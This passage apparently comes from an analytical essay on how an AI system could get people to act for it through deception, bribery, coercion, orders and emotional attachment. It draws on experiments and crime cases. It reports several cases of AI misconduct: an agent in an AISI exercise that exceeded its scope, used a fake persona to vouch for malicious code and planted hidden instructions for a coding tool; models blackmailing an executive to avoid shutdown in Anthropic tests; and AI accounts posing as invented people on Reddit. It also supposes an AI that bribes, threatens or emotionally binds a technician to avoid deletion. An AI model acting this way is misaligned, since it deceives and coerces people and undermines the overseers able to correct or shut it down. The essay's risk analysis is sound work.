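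None of the three experiments measured what people did after clicking. Clicking a link seems to take almost no effort, and many who click would presumably stop when a page asked for a password or a payment. So the rates measure how often an email gets past the first stage of a fraud, and they are too high to use as estimates of how often people would comply with more demanding requests.

### Invented people

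People who suspect a request is fake often look for a second sign that it is genuine, and AI can now fabricate one. In early 2024, a finance worker in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the company's chief financial officer. According to the Hong Kong police, the worker suspected phishing at first. The fraudsters then used AI to make deepfakes (realistic imitations) of the chief financial officer and several colleagues for a video call. They looked and sounded right, and the worker made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (about US$25 million), discovering the fraud only after checking with head office.

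Invented people can also make an argument more persuasive. On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it and publicly credit the replies that change their minds. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written replies there from dozens of accounts. The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* reports more than 1,700 comments. Some of the accounts posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

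According to Linch, the researchers claimed that their AI accounts ranked in the 98th percentile of users at changing minds. In an earlier OpenAI test, contractors had rated arguments by GPT-4o, the model Linch says the Zurich team used, at about the 78th percentile. The lies could explain the gap, but the tests also measured different things, since the Zurich study counted changes of mind and OpenAI's collected ratings of quality.

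The Zurich experiment lacked the controls to settle this. It compared the AI with the forum's ordinary users, who choose which posts to answer and may put little effort into a reply. A fair comparison would have assigned posts at random to AI and to motivated human writers. Measuring what the lies added would have required another random split, between AI accounts with and without invented life stories. The software developer Willison (2025) also points out in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that human researchers reviewed the comments before posting them, so the AI was not working alone.

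Outsiders may never be able to check the claim. The university said the results would not be published, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The main ethical objection was that nobody on the forum had agreed to take part. The moderators called the experiment "psychological manipulation", and Reddit's chief lawyer called it "improper and highly unethical". Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that the university stood by its approval of the study but gave the principal investigator a warning.

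Linch argues that the lack of consent makes the experiment more informative about real danger, because an AI trying to take power would not ask for consent either. This is a fair point about the setting, since the users were arguing as they normally would and didn't know they were in a study, but the experiment still lacked comparison groups.

### The maintainer who refused

In Zurich, researchers built the AI system to influence people. In July 2026, an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks by itself) began deceiving people without being told to. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, was running a hacking exercise on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how the agent, running on Anthropic's model Mythos 5, tried to solve the exercise through the real internet.

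According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), an AI agent wrongly concluded that a real programmer's open-source software would give it access to its simulated target. It hid malicious code in a change it proposed to the software. A maintainer, who looks after the software, must approve such a change, so the agent researched the maintainers and invented people to press them for approval.

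Reuters (2026) identified the person who first objected as Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student who was looking for projects to improve his CV. When he posted a warning, the agent replied that the code was harmless. It then joined the discussion from a second account, posing as a German engineer called Lena Brandt, and vouched for the change. Demir told Reuters that the replies made him wonder whether he was accusing someone wrongly. He ran the code in an isolated environment, asked Anthropic's chatbot Claude about it and stood by his warning. The maintainer rejected the change "for security reasons".

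The attempt failed, but one failure is little evidence of how often such attempts would work. The conditions were also unusual. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off filters that normally block dangerous hacking, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task seem impossible without going outside its intended scope. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs with several models, most of them part of one agent's sustained effort. It is unclear whether that agent understood that the people were real. Still, the incident shows that an AI system can come up with false witnesses as a means to an end, without a human telling it to deceive anyone.

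### Whether checking is enough

Checking can end a deception, but it takes time. If the clerk spent ten minutes calling the supplier about each of her 400 invoices, the calls would take 67 hours a month.

But she doesn't have to check them all. A call is worth making when *p* × *L* > *c*, where *p* is the chance that the invoice is false, *L* is the loss if it is, and *c* is the cost of the call. Suppose a call costs £5 of her time and always exposes a fraud. If one invoice in 1,000 is false, the expected loss on a £2,000 invoice is £2, and she should pay it without calling. If one in 20 invoices *with new bank details* is false, the expected loss on a £2,000 invoice of that kind is £100, and she should call. Ten such calls a month would take her less than two hours.

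The rule works because the thief needs the money sent to a new account, a rare request that the clerk can look for. Software maintainers have no similarly rare sign to look for, because every contribution they review is new code. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

AI can also fabricate the corroboration. Fraudsters did this long before AI. The FBI, for example, describes fake investment platforms that show victims fake profits to draw out larger sums. AI makes such fabrication cheaper and can extend it to live conversation. If a target checks a claim by asking others in the discussion, or by joining a video call that the sender arranged, the people who answer may be fake too.

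Fabricated witnesses are much less useful against someone who chooses which channel to check through or tests the claim directly. The call to Arup's head office exposed the fraud, though only after the money had gone. Lena Brandt's vouching for the code could not change what it did when Demir ran it. An AI system would have to corrupt the test as well, and the agent began to do this by planting hidden instructions for the AI coding tool that the maintainer used. Demir relied partly on an AI system to check the code, so such attacks could matter more as people hand more of their checking to AI.

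AI can also help detect phishing. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of their study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sorted 381 emails, catching 97.25% of the phishing emails and raising no false alarms. But only 18 of the emails were legitimate, and a filter that wrongly flagged one genuine email in ten would still have about a 15% chance of raising no false alarms on 18 such emails. Heiding and Lermen add that honest and fraudulent messages can have identical wording, and that attackers can rewrite an email until the same detector passes it. They put more hope in cryptographic proof of who sent a message.

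Deception also leaves evidence. Reuters could corroborate Demir's story from archived messages and emails, and AISI discovered the agent because its security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Late evidence may lead to an arrest or a shutdown, but it doesn't necessarily recover the money or undo an attack. The delay matters less in a long scheme, which works only if people keep believing the lie while they act on it. If a plan requires 50 people to believe a lie and each independently has a 5% chance of checking it properly, the chance that none of them does is 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or about 8%. Anyone who discovers the lie may also warn the others, as Demir did.

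## Payment and self-interest

A plan that depends on a lie can fail whenever someone checks the story. Payment avoids this risk because a person can know the truth and still say yes. It also takes little skill. An AI system could buy a server password from a technician just by offering enough and convincing her that it will pay, without having to find an argument that would persuade her to give it up.

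### When an offer is enough

In a simple model, a person accepts an offer when

*q* × *M* > *E* + *r* × *F* + *S*

*M* is the money on offer, and *q* is the chance of receiving it. *E* is the cost of the time and effort, *r* is the chance of getting caught, and *F* is the cost of getting caught. *S*, the price of conscience, is the sum that would make up for the guilt. All of these are the person's own estimates, which may be wrong.

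Here are invented numbers for three acts:

| | Photograph a shopfront | Hide a camera by a railway | Give up the server password |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer (*M*) | £15 | £400 | £5,000 |
| Value at an 80% chance of payment (*q* × *M*) | £12 | £320 | £4,000 |
| Effort (*E*) | £8 | £40 | £0 |
| Risk (*r* × *F*) | £0 | 5% × £6,000 = £300 | 20% × £200,000 = £40,000 |
| Conscience (*S*) | £0 | £100 | £20,000 |
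| Total cost | £8 | £440 | £60,000 |
| Result | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses |
| Offer needed | Over £10 | Over £550 | Over £75,000 |

The payer can raise a failed offer or take it to someone else. A person who thinks the chance of getting caught is 1% rather than 5% would put the total cost of hiding the camera at £200, and would accept the original £400. The payer could also lie about the risk, which adds deception to the payment.

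For some people, no sum would make up for the act. *S* then has no finite value, and every offer fails.

### A promise that gave way

In June 2025, a writer for Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, gave in to pressure he had promised to resist. Yudkowsky had jokingly suggested testing AI persuasion by having someone open a market and settle it as "no" unless an AI talked them into "yes". The writer opened such a market but let Manifold's users do the persuading, to get a human benchmark. He promised to try very hard to settle it as "no", and the only methods of persuasion he ruled out were violence and other crimes.

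A couple of hundred people traded in the market, and many lobbied him. Some threatened to leave him bad ratings, and he announced that he wouldn't negotiate. Bribes in play money failed because he already had plenty. One user threatened to cut off his own toes, and several offered cat pictures. Users then offered donations to charity, which he cared about more. He conceded that $10,000 in donations that would not otherwise have happened would be enough.

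The most persistent user, Tony, sent the writer long messages every day, alternately aggressive and friendly. Tony used AI to write them and to find personal details online. The two eventually met, and the writer found him pleasant. Tony also had a side bet on the market with his son, and that bet became one of the strongest appeals. On the last day several users pledged large donations, and the next morning the writer settled the market as "yes".

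The pledges came to about $4,000, and he thought that about half might have gone to charity anyway. He later said that when the market opened, he would have put his chance of giving in at about 20%. He concluded that bribery works far better when combined with other appeals. He also called persuasion "thermostatic", because the harder one side pushed him, the harder the other side pushed back.

A commenter replied that his price was simply low, and that an experiment whose result anyone can buy for $4,000 reveals little about other people. Someone who had held out would have drawn the opposite lessons. The commenter added that pressure can grow, as when one person urges a friend to drink and the whole table joins in.

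The objection about price is strong. The writer broke a promise by settling a play-money market the "wrong" way, but he lost little else, and he admitted that the exercise would have been pointless if he had been impossible to persuade. He did give in for less than half of the $10,000 he had named, which fits his view that the personal appeals helped. But the money and the appeals arrived together, so one case can't show how much each contributed.

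### The price of a mouse

Falk and Szech (2013), in *Morals and Markets*, gave people a real choice between money and the life of a mouse. When people decided alone, nearly three-quarters were willing to let the mouse die for €50 or less, while 27.1% refused even at €50, the highest sum on offer.

Common Cause Foundation's *The Mouse Paradigm* describes other participants who traded in a market with seven buyers and nine sellers. Each seller was responsible for a mouse, and 76% of the sellers agreed to let their mouse die for €10 or less. The blog post *Markets Tempt* points out that roughly a quarter of people refused under every condition.

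Falk and Szech concluded in *Morals and Markets* that markets erode moral values. Breyer and Weimann (2013), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, called that claim unfounded and argued that the results support the opposite conclusion. A later critique, also titled *Morals and Markets*, objected that the experiment's conditions differed in more than one way. For example, sellers in a market can see other people selling and can share the blame with a buyer, so trading itself may not explain the difference in results.

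This dispute matters less for inducement than for economics. Whatever the cause, most people would commit a small cruelty for a modest sum, and the sum depended on the setting as well as on the person. The experiment can't show whether anyone would refuse any sum, since a person who refuses €50 might accept €5,000. Killing a mouse is also very different from betraying an employer or a country.

### Strangers hired for sabotage

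Evidence about larger harms comes from Europe, where Western governments accuse Russia of paying strangers to carry out sabotage. Russia denies it. *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026), from the terrorism research centre ICCT, counts 151 incidents between February 2022 and February 2026 and identifies 172 perpetrators. About 95% of them were ordinary citizens with no formal link to Russian intelligence, and money was the most important motive. Even among the 26 with clear pro-Kremlin views, most were willing to accept payment.

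The sums are often small. *Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI that draws on its workshop with police, researchers and journalists, reports offers of a few dollars for graffiti, $400 for installing a camera and up to $10,000 for murder. Recruits often didn't get what they had been promised. The 18-year-old who set fire to an IKEA store in Vilnius received a used vehicle but not the €10,000.

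Recruiters often begin with a simple, low-paid task and then raise both the pay and the danger. In the model, a first payment would raise *q*, because it gives the recruit some reason to trust the payer. A first job without arrest would probably lower the recruit's estimate of *r*. Many recruits were in debt or out of work, so a few hundred euros meant more to them than to most people. Some also didn't know whom they were working for, so it would have taken less money to overcome their conscience.

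These plots often fail. In September 2024, two men travelled from Spain to Lithuania to burn a manufacturer's military equipment but could not ignite it. In October 2025, Polish and Romanian authorities stopped a plan to post incendiary parcels to Ukraine. Other plots succeed, such as the one to set fire to a Warsaw shopping centre in 2024. VSquare, an investigative news site, reports that police caught most of the people behind that year's series of attacks.

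Nobody knows how often perpetrators fail or get caught. Many incidents become public only after a successful investigation, so those who were caught are overrepresented among known perpetrators. Germany recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025, and ICCT says that authorities there rarely identify the perpetrators. Nobody knows how many people ignored or reported an offer either, so we can't use these cases to calculate how often people comply.

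Officials and journalists often call such recruits "disposable", a label Riehle (2026) disputes. In *Russia's low-level agents*, Schuurman (2026) studied 145 of them and found that more than a third took part in several operations. At least some recruits are therefore reliable enough to hire again.

The sabotage campaign is good evidence that money can recruit strangers for serious crimes, but weaker evidence that it can buy a specific result. A sponsor who wants to spread fear and occupy the police can benefit even from a botched fire, whereas someone paying for a particular password gets nothing from a failed attempt.

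### AI systems as employers

Since February 2026, AI agents have been able to hire people through RentAHuman, a website where an agent can search for workers, post a task and pay on completion. Clubic's *Les IA peuvent déjà louer des humains* reports more than 800,000 profiles but notes that this figure does not show how many people have earned anything.

*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined the 303 tasks publicly visible on 20 February. Software had posted 99 of them (32.7%), but people can use such software too, so this doesn't prove that an AI decided to hire anyone. The median pay was $25 per worker. The tasks had room for 12,049 workers, and the paper's conflicting figures imply that workers had filled either 0.8% or 2.4% of those places.

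Some postings look like an agent pursuing its own task. One agent account posted a job delivering an item to a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time. Another automated system posted a job that required workers to phone a public library and send their answers straight to a computer. Other postings were for creating accounts in bulk or, at $60 an hour, impersonating another person in job interviews. Mehta and Deshkumar attribute the fraud they observed to human operators, some of whom used software to automate it.

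By October, there were still few AI employers. iProfesional's *La plataforma donde agentes de IA pueden contratar a personas*, which summarises reporting by the Spanish newspaper El País, describes an analysis of 779 offers. Posters had labelled 87% of them as coming from humans and 72, or 9%, as coming from AI agents. Nobody can verify these labels. El País spoke to four registered workers, and none had received a job from an AI.

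Much of the rest is publicity. A man earned $70 for standing in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job", but a Hungarian artist had posted the job as part of an art project. Teletica's *Nuevo sitio web permite a la IA alquilar trabajadores humanos* (2026) relays Gizmodo's finding that the founder worked at one of the "real companies" he cited as customers. The same article mentions that for days nobody completed a $40 errand to collect a parcel in San Francisco. Pérez Colomé's *Hire a human* (2026) calls the site's success symbolic for now.

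Andon Labs, a company that lets AI agents run small businesses, provides better evidence that an AI can manage the hiring itself. For its café in Stockholm, an agent posted job adverts, read CVs, interviewed applicants by phone and made offers, according to Fortune (2026). Another agent, Luna, hired two full-time staff for a shop in San Francisco. The jobs and wages are real, but Andon Labs legally employs the shop's staff and guarantees their pay. Moneywise quotes an Andon Labs founder as saying the main aim was to show that AI can hire and manage people, so the shop is partly a demonstration.

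The staff did not always do what the AI told them. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account of its agent ordering 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. The agent suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the staff explained that the eggs would probably explode. The baristas later set up a "Hall of Shame" for the agent's stranger purchases.

### Where money runs short

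An AI needs money before it can bribe anyone, and few have earned much themselves. SMARTmania's *AI agent chtěl začít vydělávat* describes an agent called Pip that emailed the philosopher Henry Shevlin to ask for paid work. Shevlin paid it $50 for two pages about itself. At that rate, it would need well over a thousand commissions to buy the technician's password for £75,000. Theft could be faster, since a single fraud as large as the one against Arup would cover more than 200 such bribes if the thief could move the money before anyone froze it. Payments also leave traces. RUSI describes a case in which three saboteurs received about $1,000 each and analysts traced the payments to one source.

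A recruit who is paid in advance can keep the money and do nothing, while one who is promised payment afterwards may doubt that it will come. In the table, lowering the chance of payment from 80% to 40% raises the price of hiding the camera from £550 to £1,100. A payer who saves money by cheating recruits may therefore have to offer more once other recruits hear about it.

People who are offered money may also report the offer. Suppose a system offers 20 employees money for a password, and each independently has a one-in-ten chance of reporting it. The chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 88%. A system looking for someone who will accept a small payment can therefore expose its plan before it finds one.

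A payer can lower this risk by dividing a crime into errands that look harmless. A photograph of a side entrance might cost £15, and the photographer would have no reason to feel guilty or call the police. But some acts, such as giving up a password, can't be split up this way.

Rivals can also raise the price of a bribe. If the technician's employer offered £10,000 for reporting a bribe, she would give up that reward by taking the bribe, so the lowest offer she would accept would rise from £75,000 to £87,500. The employer could announce the reward without knowing who would offer a bribe or to whom. RUSI recommends such rewards for people who report attempts to recruit them for sabotage.

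### Buying and persuading

The Manifold writer asked whether it would count as AI persuasion if someone gave an AI $10,000 to bribe him, or whether the cash would be what persuaded him. A bribe can influence the technician by changing only what she thinks she stands to gain.

A company suffers the same loss whether an employee is talked into giving up a password or sells it, but the two cases call for different defences. Training staff to spot bad arguments won't stop an employee who understands the offer and wants the money, but checks on payments or a rule that two people must approve access might. The possibility of payment also limits what persuasion experiments can show about risk, because an AI that argued no better than an average person could still buy help if it had enough money.

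## Threats and orders: coercion and obedience

Someone who offers a bribe has to pay if it works, but a blackmailer doesn't have to carry out the threat if the victim gives in. An AI system with no money could therefore still threaten people, provided it could harm them or make them believe it could.

### What a threat needs

Take the AI system's threat to send the technician's private messages to her husband unless she gives up the server password. She has to fear that outcome, and she also has to believe that her answer will affect it. If she thinks the system is bluffing, or that it will send the messages whatever she does, she gains nothing by complying. Complying is better than simply refusing when

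(*a* − *b*) × *H* > *C*

*H* is the harm, *a* is the chance that it follows a refusal, *b* is the chance that it happens even if she complies, and *C* is the cost of complying. Say that exposure would be as bad for her as losing £150,000, and that she puts *a* at 80% and *b* at 30%. Giving up the password costs her £60,000 in risk and guilt, as it did when the system tried to bribe her. Complying reduces the expected harm by £75,000, so it beats refusing. But she can also tell her husband herself and report the blackmail, which in this invented example costs her £70,000 in marital trouble:

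| Choice | Expected harm from exposure | Other costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse and wait | £120,000 | £0 | £120,000 |
| Give up the password | £45,000 | £60,000 | £105,000 |
| Tell her husband and the police | £0 | £70,000 | £70,000 |

A threat therefore also works only if the victim sees no safe way out. Short deadlines and orders to tell nobody help the blackmailer by keeping the victim from thinking of the way out in the last row, or hearing about it from a friend.

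Repeated demands push victims towards exposing the secret themselves or going to the police. If each demand costs the victim £20,000, giving in once is cheaper than confessing, but giving in four times is not. A blackmailer who keeps the messages can always come back, and by the second or third demand the victim has good reason to expect more. But a victim who has broken the law for the blackmailer is harder to free than one who has only paid. If she has handed over a password, for example, going to the police means admitting to a crime of her own.

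### Models that blackmail

In 2025, Anthropic published tests in which AI models ran the email of a fictional company. In one, Claude learned that an executive was about to shut it down and that he was having an affair. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints parts of Anthropic's account, in which Claude threatened to reveal the affair to the man's wife and superiors. Models from every major provider Anthropic tested showed some willingness to do things like this. Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of runs of one version of the test. Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no such case outside experiments.

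The scenario supplied a secret, a motive and a deadline, so the 96% doesn't estimate how often a model would blackmail anyone in ordinary use. It also doesn't measure how many people would yield to such a threat, because the executive was fictional. A real one might have told his wife, or shut the system down early in the hope that it had not yet arranged to send anything. The tests do show that some models of mid-2025 would make a threat without anyone asking them to, which is worrying in itself.

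### Orders in the laboratory

People also do harmful things because someone in authority tells them to. The best-known evidence comes from experiments that the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran at Yale University in 1961 and 1962. *The Perils of Obedience* describes the basic version. A volunteer, the "teacher", read out a memory test to a "learner" strapped to a chair in another room, and was told to give him an electric shock for each mistake, using 30 switches marked from 15 to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and received no shocks, but at 150 volts he demanded to be let out, at 285 he screamed, and soon afterwards he fell silent. Whenever the teacher hesitated, an experimenter in the room told him to go on, using up to four set phrases, the last of which was "You have no other choice; you must go on."

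Twenty-five of the 40 volunteers continued to 450 volts, though psychiatrists had predicted that about one in a thousand would. This is a reason to distrust confident forecasts of what ordinary people would refuse to do, including people's forecasts about themselves.

Milgram ran 23 versions in all, and the rate of obedience varied enormously between them. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, combined 21 of them, with 740 participants, of whom 43.6% went to the end. The versions that matter most for remote influence are these:

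| What changed | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Someone else pressed the switch while the participant read out the questions | 37 of 40 (93%) |
| Nothing (the basic version) | 25 of 40 (63%) |
| The learner sat in the same room | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| The experimenter left recorded instructions | 15 of 40 (38%) |
| The experimenter left and could be reached only by telephone | 9 of 40 (23%) |
| One experimenter said stop and another said continue | 4 of 20 (20%) |
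| The learner was a friend or relative | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| Two other teachers refused | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| The participant chose the voltage | 1 of 40 (3%) |

The telephone version most resembles an AI system's position, and it cut obedience by nearly two-thirds. Because the groups were small, the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from 20 to 60 percentage points. Several participants who carried on also gave weaker shocks than instructed and didn't tell the experimenter, who could no longer see the switches. An AI system with a camera could see them. But even the telephone version began with a face-to-face meeting in a Yale laboratory, which an AI system could not arrange by itself.

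When participants could choose the voltage, the average shock stayed below 60 volts, so most of them had no wish to hurt anyone. They needed explicit orders, and most stopped obeying when someone else refused first. When somebody else pressed the switch, nearly everyone obeyed. Splitting a harmful job among several people would thus help both an AI that gives orders and one that pays.

A telephoned order can be more effective when it fits the recipient's job. In a 1966 experiment, a stranger rang hospital nurses, said he was a doctor and asked them to give a patient an excessive dose of an unfamiliar drug. Of 22 nurses, 21 would have done it if the researchers hadn't stopped them. Rank and Jacobson repeated the experiment in 1977 with a drug the nurses knew and let them talk to colleagues, and only 2 of 18 went ahead. The nurses' obedience seems to have depended largely on how easily they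 could check the order against their own knowledge or someone else's.

### How far to trust Milgram

Nobody can ethically repeat Milgram's full experiment, so later researchers have stopped it early. Jerry Burger did this in 2009 after noticing that 79% of Milgram's participants who went past 150 volts, where the learner first demanded release, continued to 450 volts. According to The Psychologist, 70% of Burger's participants were willing to go past 150 volts, compared with 82.5% of Milgram's. If 79% of that group had also continued to the end, about 55% of all Burger's participants would have reached 450 volts, but that is an extrapolation. In *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (2025), Grzyb and Dolinski found that 36 of 40 people in the standard role in Poland pressed all ten switches, up to 150 volts. Across older replications in many countries,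 full obedience ranged from 28% to 91%.

These results make it unlikely that Milgram's basic finding was a fluke, but they don't settle what it means. The psychologist Gina Perry, who went through Milgram's archive, argues that many participants realized the shocks were fake. Pacific Standard's *Electric Schlock* reports that one of Milgram's research analysts gave her reason to think most of them did. By Perry's account, only half fully believed the shocks were real, and 66% of those disobeyed. But the participants described their beliefs after the session, when those who had gone to 450 volts had a strong motive to say they had never been fooled.

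The way Milgram ran and reported his experiments also weakens the 63% as an estimate of human obedience in general. Haslam and colleagues point to recordings in which the experimenter goes well beyond his four set phrases, so some of the obedience came from harder pressure than Milgram described. Lönnqvist (2026), in *Manufacturing Pessimism*, adds that Milgram refined the procedure to produce high compliance and edited his film to play down resistance. These problems matter less for estimating what a determined controller could get people to do, since such a controller would refine the procedure too.

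Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher (not the Haslam of *Meta-Milgram*) dispute that the participants were obeying orders. They argue that people continued because they identified with the experimenter and thought they were helping science. Burger's sessions support this, since no participant continued after hearing the fourth phrase, the only one that is plainly an order. If Haslam and Reicher are right, an AI system trying to get people to do harm would first have to win them over to some purpose, and giving orders would backfire.

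### Machines and majorities

People obey machines, though apparently less readily than they obey humans. In a 2013 experiment at the University of Manitoba, Cormier and colleagues had participants rename computer files for up to 80 minutes, with a supervisor prodding them to continue when they wanted to stop. Under a human supervisor, 86% kept going to the end, compared with 46% under a small humanoid robot. The task was dull and harmless, there were only 27 participants, and the robot looked like a toy, so the result is weak evidence of how people would respond to a fluent AI system that gives orders in a hospital or a warehouse. On the phone, an AI can also avoid this disadvantage by passing for a person.

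An AI can also pose as several people and so put its target in the minority. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to match the lengths of lines after a group of actors had all given the same, obviously wrong answer. Lönnqvist reports that 32% of answers followed the group and that about 75% of participants went along at least once. *The power of social influence* (2023) cites a higher error rate for Asch's work, 36.8%, and an average of 25% across 44 close replications. In Asch's studies, most of the effect disappeared when a single ally answered correctly.

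In experiments, adults have often resisted pressure from groups of robots, while children have conformed. Chatbots may have more influence. Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, had 480 people in Japan discuss healthy eating with an AI persuader. For some of them, a second AI in the chat raised doubts and was then persuaded. These people changed their attitudes more than those who faced the persuader alone, but people changed less when the second AI stayed unconvinced. Participants knew that both were AI systems. Few people oppose healthy eating, so the experiment doesn't test whether a group of AIs could get anyone to do something they thought wrong.

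### Control by telephone

The real cases that come closest to puppeteering, the top of the scale of influence, are crimes. In each of the following schemes, strangers directed a person by phone or video call through a series of acts the person would normally have refused.

| Scheme | Known cases | Length of control | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake police calls to American restaurants and shops | More than 70, from 1994 to 2004 | Up to 3.5 hours | Some recorded; total unknown |
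| "Digital arrest" in India | 123,672 complaints in 2024 | Usually hours; over 3 months in one case | Unknown |
| Staged kidnappings of students | 8 in New South Wales, Australia, in the first seven months of 2020 | Often days | Unknown |
| Arson by fraud victims in Russia | Dozens | Often days or weeks of calls | Unknown |

The American caller claimed to be a police officer and told a manager that an employee had stolen something. He said no officer was free to come, so the manager would have to search the suspect. His instructions then escalated in small steps from searching pockets or clothing to strip searches and, in some cases, sexual assault. In the longest known case, at a McDonald's in Kentucky in 2004, he had an 18-year-old employee held in an office for three and a half hours. An assistant manager obeyed him and called in her fiancé to help. The fiancé assaulted the young woman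 on the caller's instructions.

Two other men at the same restaurant refused. The first, a cook, walked away, and the ordeal continued. When the second, a maintenance man, refused later, the assistant manager grew suspicious and called her boss, who had been asleep and knew nothing of any police officer. The caller hung up. Two of the four people he tried to direct in the office had complied. That rate can't be generalized, because the case is famous for how far it went. Four branches of another chain in Massachusetts received such calls in one night, which suggests that the caller tried many places and stayed on the line where someone went along.

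In India, fraudsters pose as police officers or federal investigators, accuse the victim of money laundering or drug trafficking, and declare a "digital arrest", which does not exist in Indian law. They order the victim to stay on a video call, often staged in a fake police station, and to transfer money for "verification". Hindustan Times' *Digital arrests* (2026) describes an elderly couple, both doctors, who were held this way for more than a fortnight and paid ₹14.85 crore (over US$1.6 million). Another victim, in Rajasthan, stayed under "arrest" for over three months and paid 42 times. Agarwal (2025), in *SC flags rising digital arrest scams*, describes a social media influencer whom callers kept isolated for nearly 40 hours, threatening to harm his family if he sought help.

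The Rajasthan victim thought the police were making the demands, so the 42 payments don't necessarily contradict the idea that repeated demands drive people to the police. By posing as the authorities, the fraudsters remove a blackmail victim's usual option of going to the police. India's chief justice missed this when he said, as Saxena (2026) reports in *'Smash The Phone, And The Arrest Ends'*, "Hit the mobile on the wall and the arrest goes." Smashing the phone does end the arrest, but someone who believes the arrest is real will expect officers at the door. Warnings don't reliably help either. *‘Shocking that mostly well-educated people fall for digital arrest scams’* (The Indian Express, 2026) quotes N. S. Nappinai, the lawyer who advises the court on these cases, as saying that victims "just freeze" even when they have heard of the fraud.

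In the official figures reported in *‘Digital arrest’* (Barik, 2026), complaints have fallen since 2024, to 58,239 in 2025 and 21,928 in the first eight months of 2026. Losses fell more slowly, so the average loss per complaint rose from about ₹156,000 to ₹295,000. Fraudsters may be choosing richer targets, or people with small losses may have stopped reporting them. Even at the peak, there was about one complaint for every 12,000 people in India. Many victims never complain, and nobody knows how many people hung up on the first call.

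Staged kidnappings use the same false accusation, but the victim also has to carry out physical acts. The callers, who usually pose as Chinese officials, tell a Chinese student abroad to cut off all contact, move to a hotel and send photographs of themselves tied up. They then demand a ransom from the parents. Eight Australian cases brought in A$3.2 million. In December 2023, police in Utah found a 17-year-old exchange student alone in a tent in the mountains after callers had told him that his family was in danger. His parents had already paid about $80,000.

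In Russia, callers have even persuaded some people to commit arson. They typically began with an ordinary bank fraud. Once the victims, many of them pensioners, had lost their savings, the callers posed as security officers and told them that setting fire to a bank, a cash machine or a military recruitment office would help catch the thieves or recover the money. The attacks came in waves, in the summer of 2023 and in December 2024. Russian officials blame Ukrainian intelligence. The victims had already lost a great deal, had come to trust the caller, and often believed they were helping the state, so the callers combined deception, inducement and fear.

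These cases go well beyond anything in the persuasion experiments. Ordinary people stripped a colleague, hid in the mountains or set fire to a building because of a phone call, with no weapon present. The callers still did not have arbitrary control, because they relied on selecting their targets and each act had to fit a story in which it was lawful, or necessary to avoid something worse.

Labour limits these schemes today, since someone has to keep talking to a victim for a fortnight. An AI system that could hold a convincing video call would remove that limit and could run thousands of such calls at once. It would have more trouble with bystanders, because the schemes depend heavily on keeping the victim isolated. In Kentucky, a single phone call to the right person ended the caller's control.

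### Prisoners in Korea

Captors who hold people physically can keep bystanders away for years. During the Korean War (1950–1953), Chinese forces tried to convert American prisoners to communism. They separated officers from their men, withheld letters from home, rewarded informers, made prisoners attend political lectures and had them write confessions that began with trivial faults. When the prisoners came home, many Americans feared that the Chinese had discovered "brainwashing".

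Edgar Schein, a psychologist who interviewed American prisoners on their release, concluded that the camps had obtained a good deal of collaboration, such as signed petitions and radio broadcasts, but had changed few people's beliefs. A US Army study classified about 15% of the prisoners as serious collaborators and about 5% as having resisted throughout. The rest had mostly complied with small demands and avoided attention. Hunger and disease, which killed more than a third of the American prisoners, gave the men strong reasons to cooperate whatever they believed.

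The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton studied a more intensive programme by interviewing 25 Westerners and 15 Chinese who had been through "thought reform" in China itself. Some of the Westerners had spent years in cells where fellow prisoners denounced them day and night until they confessed to spying. Nearly all had confessed to something, and some had half believed their confessions at the time. After their release, most were confused for a while before recovering much of their old outlook. Lifton judged that the programme had largely failed to convert them to communism. His sample left out anyone the programme had persuaded to stay in China, so he may have underestimated its success.

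The Korean figures don't have that gap, because every surviving prisoner had to choose whether to go home. About 4,400 Americans returned and 21 refused, or roughly one in 200. Some of the 21 had informed on other prisoners and feared punishment, so not all of them were converts. Most of the 21 later left China.

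## Emotional attachment

The Chinese camps controlled nearly everything in their prisoners' lives but won over very few of them. People often do far more for someone they love than for a captor, without being threatened.

In the example of the technician who has talked to an AI system every night for a year, the bond probably began when she mentioned that she dreaded going home. The system answered at once, asked why and brought it up again two days later, so she told it more. After some months, she turned to it before anyone else when she was upset. She relied on it for comfort, which is different from trusting its professional judgement. Losing it would now hurt, so the news that the company will delete it in the morning frightens her. She gives it the password partly to keep her source of comfort and partly to rescue the system.

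De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, distinguishes attachment, which makes people seek comfort from someone, from caregiving, which makes them protect someone who seems distressed. A celebrity or a favourite car can attract attachment but doesn't ask for help. An AI companion, a chatbot built for a continuing relationship, can appeal to both motives at once.

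Most of this works through a screen:

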